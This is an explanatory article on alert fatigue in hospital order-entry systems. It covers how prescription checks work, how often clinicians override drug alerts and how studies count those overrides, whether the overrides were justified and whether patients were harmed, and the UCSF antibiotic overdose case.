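# Alert fatigue and the routine override of prescribing alerts

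## How an order-entry system checks a prescription

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people see too many warnings, or too many that turn out not to matter. Much of the research on it concerns order-entry systems (computerized physician order entry, or CPOE), the software in which hospital and clinic staff enter prescriptions, laboratory tests and other instructions for a patient's care. El Camino Hospital in California ran the first successful one in the early 1970s. Current systems commonly check each prescription as the clinician enters it. If the order matches a warning rule, for instance because the new drug interacts with one the patient already takes, the system shows an alert. Clinicians routinely override these alerts, which means they go ahead with the order anyway.

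PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, describes clinicians who become desensitized to trivial warnings and then ignore critical ones too. Hospitals have used prescription-checking software for decades, so their experience is also relevant to proposals to have software check other serious human decisions, such as the choice of a military target.

### Critics and recommenders

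A recommender is software that proposes a decision before the person has made one, while a critic checks a decision the person has already proposed and objects if it finds a fault. Gertner (1994), in *Critiquing*, a dissertation proposal at the University of Pennsylvania, distinguished the two by their inputs and outputs. A recommender, which she called an "expert system", takes a description of the problem and produces a solution. A critic takes the description and the user's own solution, and produces comments on that solution. For a patient with an infection, a recommender would name an antibiotic, whereas a critic would check the one the doctor had picked.

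The idea of a program that critiques a medical plan comes from anesthesia. ATTENDING, which Gertner identifies as the first program to be called a "critiquing system", reviewed a doctor's anesthetic plan before surgery. Perry Miller, an assistant professor of anesthesiology at Yale, presented it in *Critiquing Anesthetic Management* (1983). The program represented anesthetic choices as a hierarchy, with large decisions branching into smaller ones, and linked the branches to notes on what particular medical problems mean for anesthesia. It evaluated the plan against this network, looked for suitable alternatives, and wrote a prose critique that discussed the risks of the various techniques. The critique also confirmed the choices that the program rated acceptable, which a modern prescribing alert does not do.

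According to Gertner, Miller worried that some doctors would get frustrated with a program that recommends a plan and stop using it, and that others would take its advice too literally, without weighing it. He expected such a program to clash regularly with doctors who had their own reasons for choosing differently, because anesthetists vary in experience and preference and often no single plan is correct. Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, objected that programs built to simulate a physician's reasoning end up "trying to tell a physician how to practice medicine". At that stage, ATTENDING was an experimental teaching aid for anesthesia residents.

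ONCOCIN, a program for cancer treatment, began as a recommender that worked from established treatment protocols. Doctors had to justify each departure from its decision, and when they complained, the developers rebuilt it as a critic. The new version still worked out its own plan but withheld it, prompted the doctor for hers, and listed the significant differences. Many order-entry systems are critics that nonetheless prompt doctors for a reason at each override, which is what ONCOCIN's developers adopted critiquing to avoid.

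Software can reason well and still be used as a critic. Gertner's critic was built on top of TraumAID, a program that planned emergency care for penetrating wounds to the chest and abdomen. Expert judges compared the program's plans with the care patients had received in 97 cases. They rated the actual care unacceptable in 14 cases and the program's plans unacceptable in 4. Gertner still argued against issuing the plans as orders, because she thought doctors would not give up their own judgment to follow them and had no need to consult them unless something in their own plan was wrong. She wanted the critic to comment only on significant problems, not on trivial differences or things the doctor already knew.

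She also distinguished critics from the hospital alert systems of her day, which ran long lists of rules over stored patient data. Those systems didn't consider what the doctor intended, so they could alert the doctor to a problem he or she was already dealing with. They applied each rule separately and could give irrelevant or conflicting advice for a patient with two interacting conditions. Clinicians acknowledged the alerts, though often after a long delay, and even then it was unclear how often they acted on them.

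The prescription check in a modern order-entry system is a critic by the definition above, because it responds to an order that a clinician has proposed. But its knowledge is closer to that of the old rule lists. A simple interaction check contains no information about the clinician's plan, including any plan to manage the danger in question. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* (2010) describes a fuller critic, ASTI 3, which compares a prescription with five guidelines on cardiovascular risk and generates a text explaining why a treatment outside the guidelines is a poor choice. Most prescribers encounter simpler checks, and a single order is enough to show how these work.

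### One order, from entry to log

A doctor might order trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic combination, for a urinary infection in a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. This would cause a drug-drug interaction, meaning that one drug changes the effect of another when a patient takes both. Sulfamethoxazole slows the liver's breakdown of warfarin, so more warfarin stays in the blood and the patient may bleed. The doctor can avoid the problem by choosing a different antibiotic, or manage it by adjusting the warfarin and repeating a clotting test within days.

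The doctor selects the antibiotic from a list and enters the dose, route and frequency. Unlike a typed note, this selection gives the order a code that software can look up.

The software pairs the new drug with every drug on the patient's medication list, so nine current medicines make nine pairs to check. If a clinician enters ten medicines from scratch, as can happen at a hospital admission, the total is 45 pairs. The 2014 edition of the US certification rules, reproduced in *Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks (MU2)* on the wiki of the open-source records project OpenEMR, requires the system to show the warning before the clinician completes the order, and to base it on the patient's medication and allergy lists.

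The software looks up each pair in a drug database, which few hospitals write themselves. According to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, local enthusiasts built and tested most of the early systems of the 1990s and 2000s and fitted them to their own patients. A 2009 law then paid hospitals and doctors to adopt certified electronic records, and a later stage of the program required them to keep interaction and allergy checks switched on for the whole reporting period. Between 2013 and 2014, the share of non-federal acute care hospitals with certified records rose from 59 to 97 percent, and the share of office-based physicians from 48 to 74 percent. This demand called for products that would work with any record system. Most decision-support tools now come from companies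 other than the one that sold the hospital its records software, and they fit local conditions less closely. This matters when reading older studies, because several of the encouraging early results came from systems that hospitals had built for themselves.

For warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the system finds a rule in its interaction database. A typical rule contains the two drugs or drug classes, a severity grade, and text on the likely effect and how to manage it. A match does not always produce an alert, because the hospital can decide which grades to show. The 2014 certification rules required developers to make the severity level of interaction warnings adjustable, but only by administrators or another identified group of users. A doctor who finds the warnings useless may therefore be unable to change the setting. The setting matters a good deal because the databases list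 many interactions that seldom hurt anyone.

**Display.** If the grade is high enough, the alert appears. In its guidance *Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE* (2024), ONC, the federal office that runs the certification program, covers the existence of the check but lets the software developer decide how the alert is displayed. A passive alert stays on the screen and needs no response, while an interruptive alert stops the user's work until they respond.

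Interruptive alerts can be soft stops or hard stops. The doctor can dismiss a soft stop without anyone else's approval, sometimes after giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the antibiotic order, or lets it through only if a third party, such as a pharmacist, approves it. The warfarin pair is dangerous enough that researchers chose it for a randomized trial of a hard stop.

A doctor who gets a soft stop can cancel the order, change it or override the alert. An override reason is the doctor's explanation for going ahead, picked from a menu or typed in. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review from 2020, gives examples from dose alerts: "will monitor as recommended", "will adjust the dose", "patient has already tolerated". Each describes the patient or what the doctor plans to do next. The reason may be true, or it may just be the quickest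 to click, and reviewers in the included studies had to check the patient's chart to find out.

The system logs the alert, the response and any reason given, and the order goes on to the pharmacy or stays blocked. Researchers rely heavily on these logs, but they have to decide what each click means. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (2026), which studied reminders about preventive and chronic care rather than drug alerts, counted a response only if the alert triggered an action such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis. It counted acknowledging, deferring or dismissing an alert as no response. Under that coding, a doctor who reads a warfarin warning carefully, clicks "acknowledge" and orders a clotting test from another screen would probably be counted the same as one who never read it.

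The sequence can also fail before any alert appears. ONC expects checks only on structured data, so a warfarin prescription recorded as a typed remark ("on blood thinner, outside clinic") may not trigger an alert. The functional model from HL7, which writes health data standards, allows but does not require a system to warn the prescriber that it will not check uncoded drugs. ONC also requires the check during order entry, but not when someone updates the medication list. If the doctor orders the antibiotic on Monday and a nurse adds warfarin to the list on Tuesday, a certified system does not have to check the combination.

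### The main types of alert

Besides an interaction alert, the same antibiotic order could set off several others at once. An allergy alert appears if the record lists a reaction to sulfa drugs; for certification, ONC counts other recorded adverse reactions as well as true allergies. A duplicate alert appears if a colleague has already ordered the same drug or, in many systems, another drug of the same class. A dose alert compares the amount and frequency with a permitted range, which may depend on age or weight. A kidney-function alert uses a laboratory result. The kidneys clear much of this antibiotic from the body, so a patient with poor kidney function needs a smaller dose or a different drug.

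The types of alert need different data, which affects how closely each can be tailored to the patient. The simplest interaction alert needs only two drug codes. A kidney-function alert cannot work without a recent measurement of the patient's kidney function. The US certification criterion for order-entry checks covers only interactions and allergies.

### Four outcomes

Because an override doesn't show whether the alert deserved attention, some researchers assess the alert and the clinician's response separately. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, assessed whether the alerts in a passive system were clinically appropriate and also examined how physicians responded to them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a 2022 study of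 two Saudi hospitals, likewise used one set of criteria for whether an alert should have appeared and another for whether the override was appropriate.

The answers to the two questions combine to give four outcomes. In the table, an alert is correct if it points to a real problem for this patient and mistaken if it does not.

| | Clinician heeds the alert | Clinician overrides the alert |
|---|---|---|
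| **Correct alert** | The patient does take warfarin. The doctor switches to another antibiotic and removes the danger. | The patient takes both drugs. Bleeding may follow, unless the doctor manages the risk in another way. |
| **Mistaken alert** | The patient stopped warfarin months ago, but the list still shows it. The doctor gives up a suitable antibiotic for no benefit. | The patient gets the suitable antibiotic. The alert has cost the doctor some time and attention. |

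The upper right cell combines two different kinds of override. A doctor may override a correct alert because she did not read it, or she may override it because the alternatives are worse for this infection and arrange a clotting test for three days later. Reviewers could well judge the second override appropriate, meaning clinically justified for that patient, even though the interaction is real. Overriding a correct alert is therefore not necessarily an error, and a study that counts every such override as one will overstate the harm from overriding.

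The lower left cell, where a clinician heeds a mistaken alert, gets less attention than it should. The patient may end up with a less effective drug or wait longer for treatment, even though heeding the alert looks like the safe response. A hospital where clinicians obeyed every alert would have many of these cases.

All four cells of the table describe cases in which an alert appeared. The table leaves out the Monday antibiotic and the typed remark about a blood thinner, where the danger was real but the screen showed nothing. *On the alert*, the report of a European workshop from 2013, treated missing alerts as the other half of the design problem, because too many alerts distract prescribers and too few let possible harms go by. An alert log doesn't record the alerts that never appeared. It also usually doesn't show which row of the table an alert belongs in, because that depends on whether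 the patient still takes warfarin, which someone can find out only by opening the chart or asking.

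## How often alerts are overridden and how the rate is counted

The override rate is the number of overridden alerts divided by the number shown. Anyone with an alert log can calculate it, but the log seldom shows which warnings deserved attention. Many of the published rates are for drug-drug interaction alerts. Two recent reviews averaged these rates, and their results differed by ten percentage points.

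O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in the preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, which has not been peer reviewed, put the average override rate at 79.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 73.0 to 86.7 percent. Their review included 44 studies, 25 of which reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and put the average at 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 85 to 95 percent, which barely overlaps the preprint's.

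### Why the two averages differ

Both reviews averaged results that vary widely. In the preprint, the rates in individual studies range from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. The 2024 review reports an I² of 100 percent, where I² is the estimated share of variation between studies that comes from real differences rather than chance. Values near 100 are partly due to the size of the studies. Chance has little effect on a rate measured over 50,000 alerts, so almost any difference between two studies of that size counts as real. Still, the result means that there is no single underlying rate for the average to estimate. The interval of 85 to 95 percent applies to the average, and the rate at a particular hospital can fall far outside it.

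The result therefore depends on which studies a review includes and how much weight each one gets. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, lists 34 studies, 29 of which give both the number of interaction alerts and the number of overrides. The average override rate is 81 percent if each of the 29 studies counts equally. It rises to 90 percent if each alert counts equally, because the largest studies tend to have high rates. The largest, *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, by Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), supplies about three quarters of the 4 million alerts, and clinicians at its ten US sites overrode 91 percent of theirs. Weighting alone can produce a gap as large as the one between the two reviews, but this doesn't establish that weighting caused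 that gap.

Villa Zapata and colleagues offer several reasons for the variation between studies. Researchers define overrides in different ways. Hospitals display alerts differently and choose which interactions to warn about. Half of the studies collected data for less than a year, and the shortest ran for four days. The studies also did not report which drug database had supplied the alert rules.

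Reported override rates have long varied widely. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 papers on drug safety alerts of all kinds and found override rates of 49 to 96 percent. For interaction alerts alone, rates ranged from 55 to 98 percent in the studies that Villa Zapata and colleagues collected. On average, clinicians override roughly 80 to 90 percent of interaction alerts, but this average is a poor guide to the rate at any one hospital.

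### Alert types and settings

Override rates are easier to compare within one hospital than between hospitals, because the software and counting method stay the same. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* provides the largest set of such comparisons, covering 4.4 million alerts, all soft stops, at two hospitals in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017. Clinicians overrode 95.2 percent of them. The rate was high for all the common alert types and lower for a few rare ones.

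Duplicate-drug alerts made up 80 percent of the total. Without them, clinicians would have seen only a fifth as many alerts, but the override rate would have risen slightly, to 96.9 percent. A hospital that judged their removal by the override rate would conclude that it had made alerting worse.

The Riyadh outpatient clinics had a higher override rate than the wards, 97.8 against 93.6 percent, even though the wards produced far more alerts, about 324 per 100 medication orders against 39 in the clinics. This doesn't fit a simple rule that more alerts lead to more overriding, but the two groups of patients and their drugs differ in many other ways.

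Severity makes some difference to the override rate. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, found that providers overrode nearly 96 percent of about 16,000 interaction alerts, and 87 percent of the high-priority ones. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, looked only at interactions that the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, graded "very severe". Prescribers had to type a reason and confirm it with a password to override one of these alerts, and they still overrode 88.2 percent of them. The rate varied widely between drug pairs with the same grade and display. It was 43.4 percent for droperidol or pimozide (which can both disturb the heart rhythm) with a macrolide antibiotic, and 94.5 percent for certain statins with an azole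 antifungal.

Clinicians override some alerts much less often than average. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers, such as ibuprofen, for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. From 2020 to 2024, clinicians overrode 37 percent of 2,361 alerts, but the rate was 4 percent in emergency care and 57 percent in rheumatology. They overrode 60 percent of the alerts for patients who had already had a drug of this kind, and about 4 percent of the rest. Rheumatology patients often take these painkillers for years, which may account for part of the gap between the specialties.

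The people who see the alerts differ between studies too. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* counted overrides by physicians. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, excluded alerts shown to pharmacists at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports a 98 percent override rate for 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, and pharmacists saw the largest share of those. Including pharmacists could raise the rate, because a pharmacist checking an order may be alerted to a danger that the doctor has already considered.

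*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) reports one of the lowest override rates for interaction alerts, from a three-year study of 36 primary care practices in Massachusetts affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The organization had repeatedly revised its interaction database to remove unimportant warnings. The table compares this rate with the others.

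| Type of alert | Setting | Alerts | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose range | Riyadh, all patients | 491,830 | 97.8% |
| Drug interaction | Riyadh, all patients | 318,809 | 97.3% |
| Duplicate drug | Riyadh, all patients | 3,549,736 | 94.7% |
| Drug allergy | Riyadh, all patients | 12,187 | 91.3% |
| Egg allergy | Riyadh, all patients | 226 | 64.2% |
| All types | Riyadh, outpatients | 1,652,434 | 97.8% |
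| All types | Riyadh, inpatients | 2,794,296 | 93.6% |
| Drug interaction | Medina, inpatients | 7,098 | 92.3% |
| Drug interaction, "very severe" only | Leuven, inpatients and day care | 38,409 | 88.2% |
| Drug interaction | Massachusetts, primary care | 24,849 | 60.2% |
| Painkiller unsuited to the patient's genes | Several specialties, 2020–2024 | 2,361 | 37% |

### Repeated alerts

Suppose the software warns about warfarin and an antibiotic six times for one patient, because staff change or renew the orders several times, and the doctors override all six warnings. Four other patients get one warning each, and their doctors accept two of the four. The doctors have overridden eight of ten alerts, so 80 percent of the interruptions ended in an override. But there were only five distinct problems, and the doctors went ahead in three of them, so the override rate for decisions about patients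 is 60 percent.

Repeated alerts will usually push the override rate up. A doctor who accepts a warning about two drugs normally drops one of them, so the warning doesn't recur. After an override, both drugs stay on the list, and the next change to either order can trigger the same alert again. A single prescription can also produce several alerts at once. In Riyadh, a doctor prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could trigger several duplicate-drug alerts.

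*Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) shows how much merging repeated alerts can reduce the count. The researchers' hospital in Hokkaido, Japan, used a hard stop for drug pairs that the package inserts say not to combine. To override it, the doctor had to phone a pharmacist for a password that changed every day. The hospital logged 1,449 of these alerts in one year. Merging repeats from the same day for the same patient, drug pair and doctor left 531, and also merging repeats across a patient's later visits left 170. Doctors had overridden 111 of these 170, or 65.3 percent.

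The Hokkaido log also contained repeats that would lower a raw override rate. Some doctors who did not know the system clicked "cancel", thinking this would dismiss the alert. When they found that they had cancelled the order, they entered it again and phoned for the password. Others cancelled on purpose, then reconsidered and reordered the same two drugs. Counting every cancellation as acceptance would turn each of these episodes into one acceptance and one override, a 50 percent override rate, although the patient got both drugs.

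The same set of alerts can produce different override counts. The table compiled by Villa Zapata and colleagues contains two entries with 24,849 alerts, both from two Massachusetts sites over 36 months. One, from Slight and colleagues, lists 14,966 overrides, and the other, from a 2015 paper by Beeler and colleagues, lists 13,766. If these are the same alerts, as the matching totals suggest, the difference of 1,200 overrides must come from the researchers' choices and not from what the doctors did. The second count gives an override rate of 55.4 percent, the bottom of the range in O'Sullivan and colleagues' preprint.

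### What counts as acceptance

An override is also hard to define. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, reviewed 22 earlier systematic reviews and used the term for dismissing an alert, responding only in part, or not responding at all. The override rate was among the measures they found most often, but only one of the 22 reviews gave a working definition of alert fatigue, so a high override rate alone should not be treated as a measurement of alert fatigue.

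The acceptance rate also depends on what is counted. *Universal Patient Identifier and Interoperability for Detection of Serious Drug Interactions* sorted the responses to 242,646 serious interactions into three groups. Prescribers overrode 73.5 percent, abandoned the order in 16.5 percent and replaced the drug in 10.0 percent. They accepted 26.5 percent of the warnings if abandoning an order counts as acceptance, but 10.0 percent if acceptance requires a safer replacement. The log doesn't show which figure is better, since a doctor may abandon an order because of the warning, for an unrelated reason, or to enter it again a minute later.

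Hard stops also distort the rate. In the Massachusetts system, a doctor who received an alert of the highest level had to discontinue one of the drugs to proceed. Including these alerts in the total lowers the override rate, even if every doctor disagreed with the warning.

Alerts that recommend only monitoring may distort the override rate most. A doctor who follows the alert's advice and manages the warfarin interaction with a clotting test still has to override the alert to order the antibiotic. Van De Sijpe and colleagues point out that overrides in Leuven also included cases where a doctor passed an alert and then stopped one of the drugs or ordered a heart tracing.

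In Medina, physicians overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts. They gave "will monitor as recommended" as the reason for 2,168 of these overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" for another 1,781. Counting both groups as following the alert would lower the override rate from 92 to 37 percent.

That correction would be too generous, because providers do not always do what they say they will. Wright and colleagues note that doctors often justify an override by saying they will do something, which then takes a separate step later unless the alert itself lets them order it. Slight and colleagues checked whether providers followed through. They drew 496 overrides from the 62 providers with the highest override rates, set aside those they judged inappropriate, and searched the charts of the remaining patients. They allowed three weeks for a clotting test. Providers had promised to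 monitor the patient in 121 of these cases and had done so in 43 of them, or 35.5 percent, although the software let them order follow-up tests at the time of the override. They had promised to adjust the dose in 35 cases and had done so in 21.

These doctors overrode the most alerts in the practices, so other doctors may well keep more of their promises. But if the Medina physicians had kept their promises at the same rates, and each kept promise counted as an acceptance, their override rate would be about 66 percent.

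## Which overrides are justified, and what harm is missed or prevented

Alert logs don't show which overrides were justified or dangerous, so researchers review the patient records for a sample of overrides and judge whether each override was appropriate. A few teams have also followed the patients to find out whether the drug harmed them.

### How reviewers judge an override

The reviewers are mostly pharmacists and doctors, using criteria their team has written for each type of alert. For an allergy alert, they may check whether the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction. If the prescriber overrode an alert by promising to monitor the patient, they may check whether anyone ordered the test in time. Often two people judge the same override and a third settles disagreements.

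In the Massachusetts primary care study of 24,849 interaction alerts, Slight and colleagues took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates among those who had received at least 20 alerts, and drew eight overrides at random from each. A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 338 of these 496 overrides, or 68.2 percent, to be appropriate. Of the 158 judged inappropriate, 45 put the patient at risk of a sharp drop in blood pressure, 34 of serotonin syndrome (a toxic reaction to too much serotonin) and 26 of heart damage or a dangerous heart rhythm. The study did not check whether any of these patients came to harm.

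The sample covers 3.3 percent of the overrides, all from the prescribers who overrode most. People who dismiss nearly everything probably dismiss more valid warnings too, so the appropriate share across all prescribers may well be above 68 percent. But the panel was lenient in passing many overrides before anyone had checked the prescriber's stated reason. A pharmacist who then read the charts found support for the reason in only 214 of the 338 cases. By that stricter standard, 43 percent of the 496 overrides were justified.

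The criteria were also strict because the panel sorted overrides largely by drug pair and counted certain pairs as inappropriate for almost any patient. These included sildenafil with tamsulosin (a prostate drug), one of the most common pairs in the sample. If a different panel had accepted all 45 overrides in the blood-pressure group, the share judged appropriate would have been 77 percent.

Another study, included in the 2020 review of 23 studies *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, probably used the same alerts as the primary care study. Karen Nanji, a co-author of the primary care study, led this one. It covered outpatients over the same three years and found the same 60.2 percent override rate for interaction alerts. But its reviewers reached a very different result, judging only 12 percent of the interaction overrides appropriate.

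Reviewers within a team agree well, with kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.97 in the 2020 review (0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But a high kappa only shows that two people applied the same criteria in the same way, not that the criteria were right. Two teams can each agree internally while one arrives at 12 percent and the other at 68 percent.

How a study selects overrides can also skew the share judged appropriate. In the 2020 review, that share ranges from 0 to 95 percent for interaction alerts. The 0 percent figure comes from 15 interaction alerts in a study of overrides that prescribers had labelled "inaccurate warning". Park and colleagues' selection would tend to raise the share, because they chose 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, expecting those alerts to be less relevant.

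Hindsight also makes overrides hard to judge fairly. Reviewers read the record weeks or years later, when it contains test results the prescriber had not seen. It may also lack things the prescriber knew, such as a conversation with the patient or a plan agreed on a ward round. Pharmacists at the university hospital in Leuven avoided much of this problem by reviewing overrides as part of patient care. Van De Sijpe and colleagues found that the pharmacists recommended a change after 3.2 percent of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2 percent of these recommendations. The pharmacists objected far less often than reviewers did in the Massachusetts study, even though all the Leuven alerts concerned "very severe" interactions. But they probably needed a stronger reason to object, since a pharmacist may disagree with an override and still not think it worth a call.

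### Which alerts clinicians override wrongly

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. One team judged all the alert types, which makes the differences between them easier to trust. About 60 percent of the overrides were appropriate overall, but the share ranged from 98 percent for duplicate-drug alerts to 2.2 percent for alerts about kidney function.

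The table compares these results with three other studies from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The outpatient column shows the study with the 12 percent figure. Both intensive-care columns show data from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, before and after it replaced its own order-entry software with a commercial product in 2015. Formulary alerts prompt the prescriber to switch to a drug on the hospital's preferred list.

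| Share of overrides judged appropriate | Outpatients, 2009–2011 | Inpatients, Nanji and colleagues | Intensive care, old software | Intensive care, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | – | – |
| Drug allergy | 92% | 96.5% | 94% | 83.4% |
| Formulary | 57% | 82.5% | – | – |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 62% | 84% | 82% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26.4% | 57% | 14.3% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2.2% | 27% | 87.5% |

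Clinicians were usually right to override duplicate and allergy alerts. The share of overrides that were wrong was highest for age alerts, which warn that a drug is risky for older people, and for kidney-function alerts under the older software. Interaction alerts have no consistent place in this ranking, for the reasons given above.

The kidney-function row changes most from left to right, and the change in software is a likely reason. Brigham and Women's had tuned its old kidney alerts to be as specific as possible, so overriding one was usually a mistake. Under the new software, about half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium. The old system had not shown these alerts, and reviewers considered them clinically insignificant.

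Clinicians at the hospital seem to have stopped responding to the new kidney alerts. In one year, they overrode all 37,100 alerts that called for a dose change and all 5,095 that advised against a drug, according to EHRIntelligence. Reviewers judged 90.5 percent of the dose-change overrides appropriate, but they also found that only 12.5 percent of the dose-change alerts should have appeared. If the 9.5 percent of overrides that were wrong all concerned valid alerts, clinicians wrongly dismissed about three quarters of the valid ones. A high share of appropriate overrides can therefore occur when clinicians override every alert and most alerts are mistaken.

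A low share of justified overrides can be equally misleading. The table's 14.3 percent for age alerts in intensive care under the new software means that reviewers accepted three of 21 overrides. Staff overrode only 2.3 percent of these alerts, so unjustified overrides were rare.

### Harm after an override

Only five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review looked for adverse drug events, meaning harm to a patient caused by a drug. All five found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

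The intensive-care study of the new software gives the most detail. It covered 2,448 overrides from July 2016 to April 2017, limited to alerts chosen in a pilot study for their frequency and the severity of the possible harm. Two pharmacists judged 81.6 percent of the overrides appropriate. In the 1,636 cases where the patient received the drug, reviewers searched the chart for the harm the alert had warned about. Two other reviewers, who did not know whether the override had been judged appropriate, then decided whether the drug had caused the harm.

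The team found 56 events, at a rate of 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The sixfold difference remained after they adjusted for age, sex and the severity of organ failure, but this kind of study cannot show that the overrides caused it.

In 52 of the 56 events, something other than the drug, such as the illness itself, could have been responsible. Thirty-six of the events were abnormal intervals on a heart tracing, which raise the risk of a dangerous rhythm but do not injure the patient. One patient, whose tracing was already abnormal on admission, died a few days after his or her heart stopped. A doctor had overridden an alert about adding trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to the antiviral drug ritonavir. The reviewers classed the event as possibly related to the override.

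Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, studied alerts about excessive doses in intensive care. They found the same pattern at a lower level, with 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. Harm was also rare under the hospital's older software. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes a review of more than 47,000 overridden intensive-care alerts, in which researchers found seven adverse drug events.

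A wrong override is riskier than a justified one, though it usually does no detectable harm. But justified overrides are so much more common that they may account for most of the events. In the study with 56 events, the published rates imply that roughly three quarters followed overrides that reviewers had called appropriate, so most would still have happened if every wrong override had been eliminated. A patient can be harmed even when the doctor had good reasons to accept the risk.

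### The antibiotic overdose at UCSF

Averages like these can hide the rare override that nearly kills someone. In July 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease entered UCSF's Benioff Children's Hospital in San Francisco for a routine colonoscopy, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). The hospital gave him 39 pills of Septra (trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole), the antibiotic in the warfarin example, instead of one. That count comes from Robert Wachter, who headed hospital medicine at UCSF and later centered a book on the case, in UCSF's *Robert Wachter examines highs and lows digitizing health care new book* (2015).

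In IHI's *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter explains that the error began because the doctor did not realize the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram instead of milligrams. The system therefore multiplied the intended dose by the boy's weight, which must have been about 39 kilograms.

The software warned the doctor that this was an overdose, and the doctor clicked out of the alert. It also alerted the pharmacist, who did the same. In the earlier table, both count as overrides of a correct alert. Wachter points to the volume of alerts at UCSF, which was 30,000 a month for doctors and 160,000 for pharmacists.

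Nothing in the system stopped the order after that. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), the pharmacy's equipment produced the dose in sealed, bar-coded packets. The nurse had doubts, but the system confirmed the dose. A bar-code check compares the tablets with the order, so it can't detect an error in the order itself. The World's *When technology goes wrong your doctors office it can have serious consequences* (2016) reports that the nurse later told Wachter she had thought "what a good kid he is" for swallowing all the tablets.

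Just past midnight, the boy complained of numbness and tingling all over his body. Hours after taking the pills, he had a major seizure and stopped breathing. The staff called an emergency team, and he survived.

Wachter presents the case as alert fatigue, whereas The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that staff kept the dose at each check because they all trusted the electronic record. These explanations describe nearly opposite attitudes to the same software, but each may be true of different people. The doctor and the pharmacist disregarded the software's alerts, while the nurse relied on its confirmation of the dose. An extract from Wachter's account on the blog Slackfeed (2015) indicates that the hospital, UCSF, had also decided against maximum dose limits in the system that would have greyed out doses several times above the published maximum.

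### Do alerts reduce prescribing errors?

Studies of overrides leave out the alerts that clinicians accept. Clinicians in the Massachusetts practices accepted 9,883 alerts in three years, and even if only a small share of those were valid, they could have prevented some harm. To measure that benefit, researchers have to compare prescribing with and without alerts.

The broadest recent comparison is *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review in *Applied Clinical Informatics*. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of its 69 studies (84 percent). Randomized trials, the stronger design, found improvement less often, in 8 of 13 cases. Alerts improved prescribing in 50 of the 56 non-randomized studies, most of which compared prescribing before and after a hospital switched the alerts on.

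Results also varied by alert type:

| Type of alert | Studies in which prescribing improved |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 4 of 4 |
| Formulary | 8 of 9 |
| Dose range | 6 of 7 |
| Laboratory result, such as kidney function | 9 of 11 |
| Drug interaction | 5 of 10 |
| Patient's other illnesses | 4 of 8 |

Interaction alerts, the type with the most research on overrides, have one of the weakest records of preventing harm. Dose and laboratory alerts do better, which fits the finding that clinicians are usually wrong to override well-designed kidney alerts.

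The tallies only count studies, so a tiny improvement in prescribing counts as much as a large one. Most of the studies also did not meet the review's quality criteria. Only 12 of the 56 non-randomized studies accounted for seasonal changes in prescribing, and only 2 of the 13 trials concealed upcoming group assignments from the people enrolling participants.

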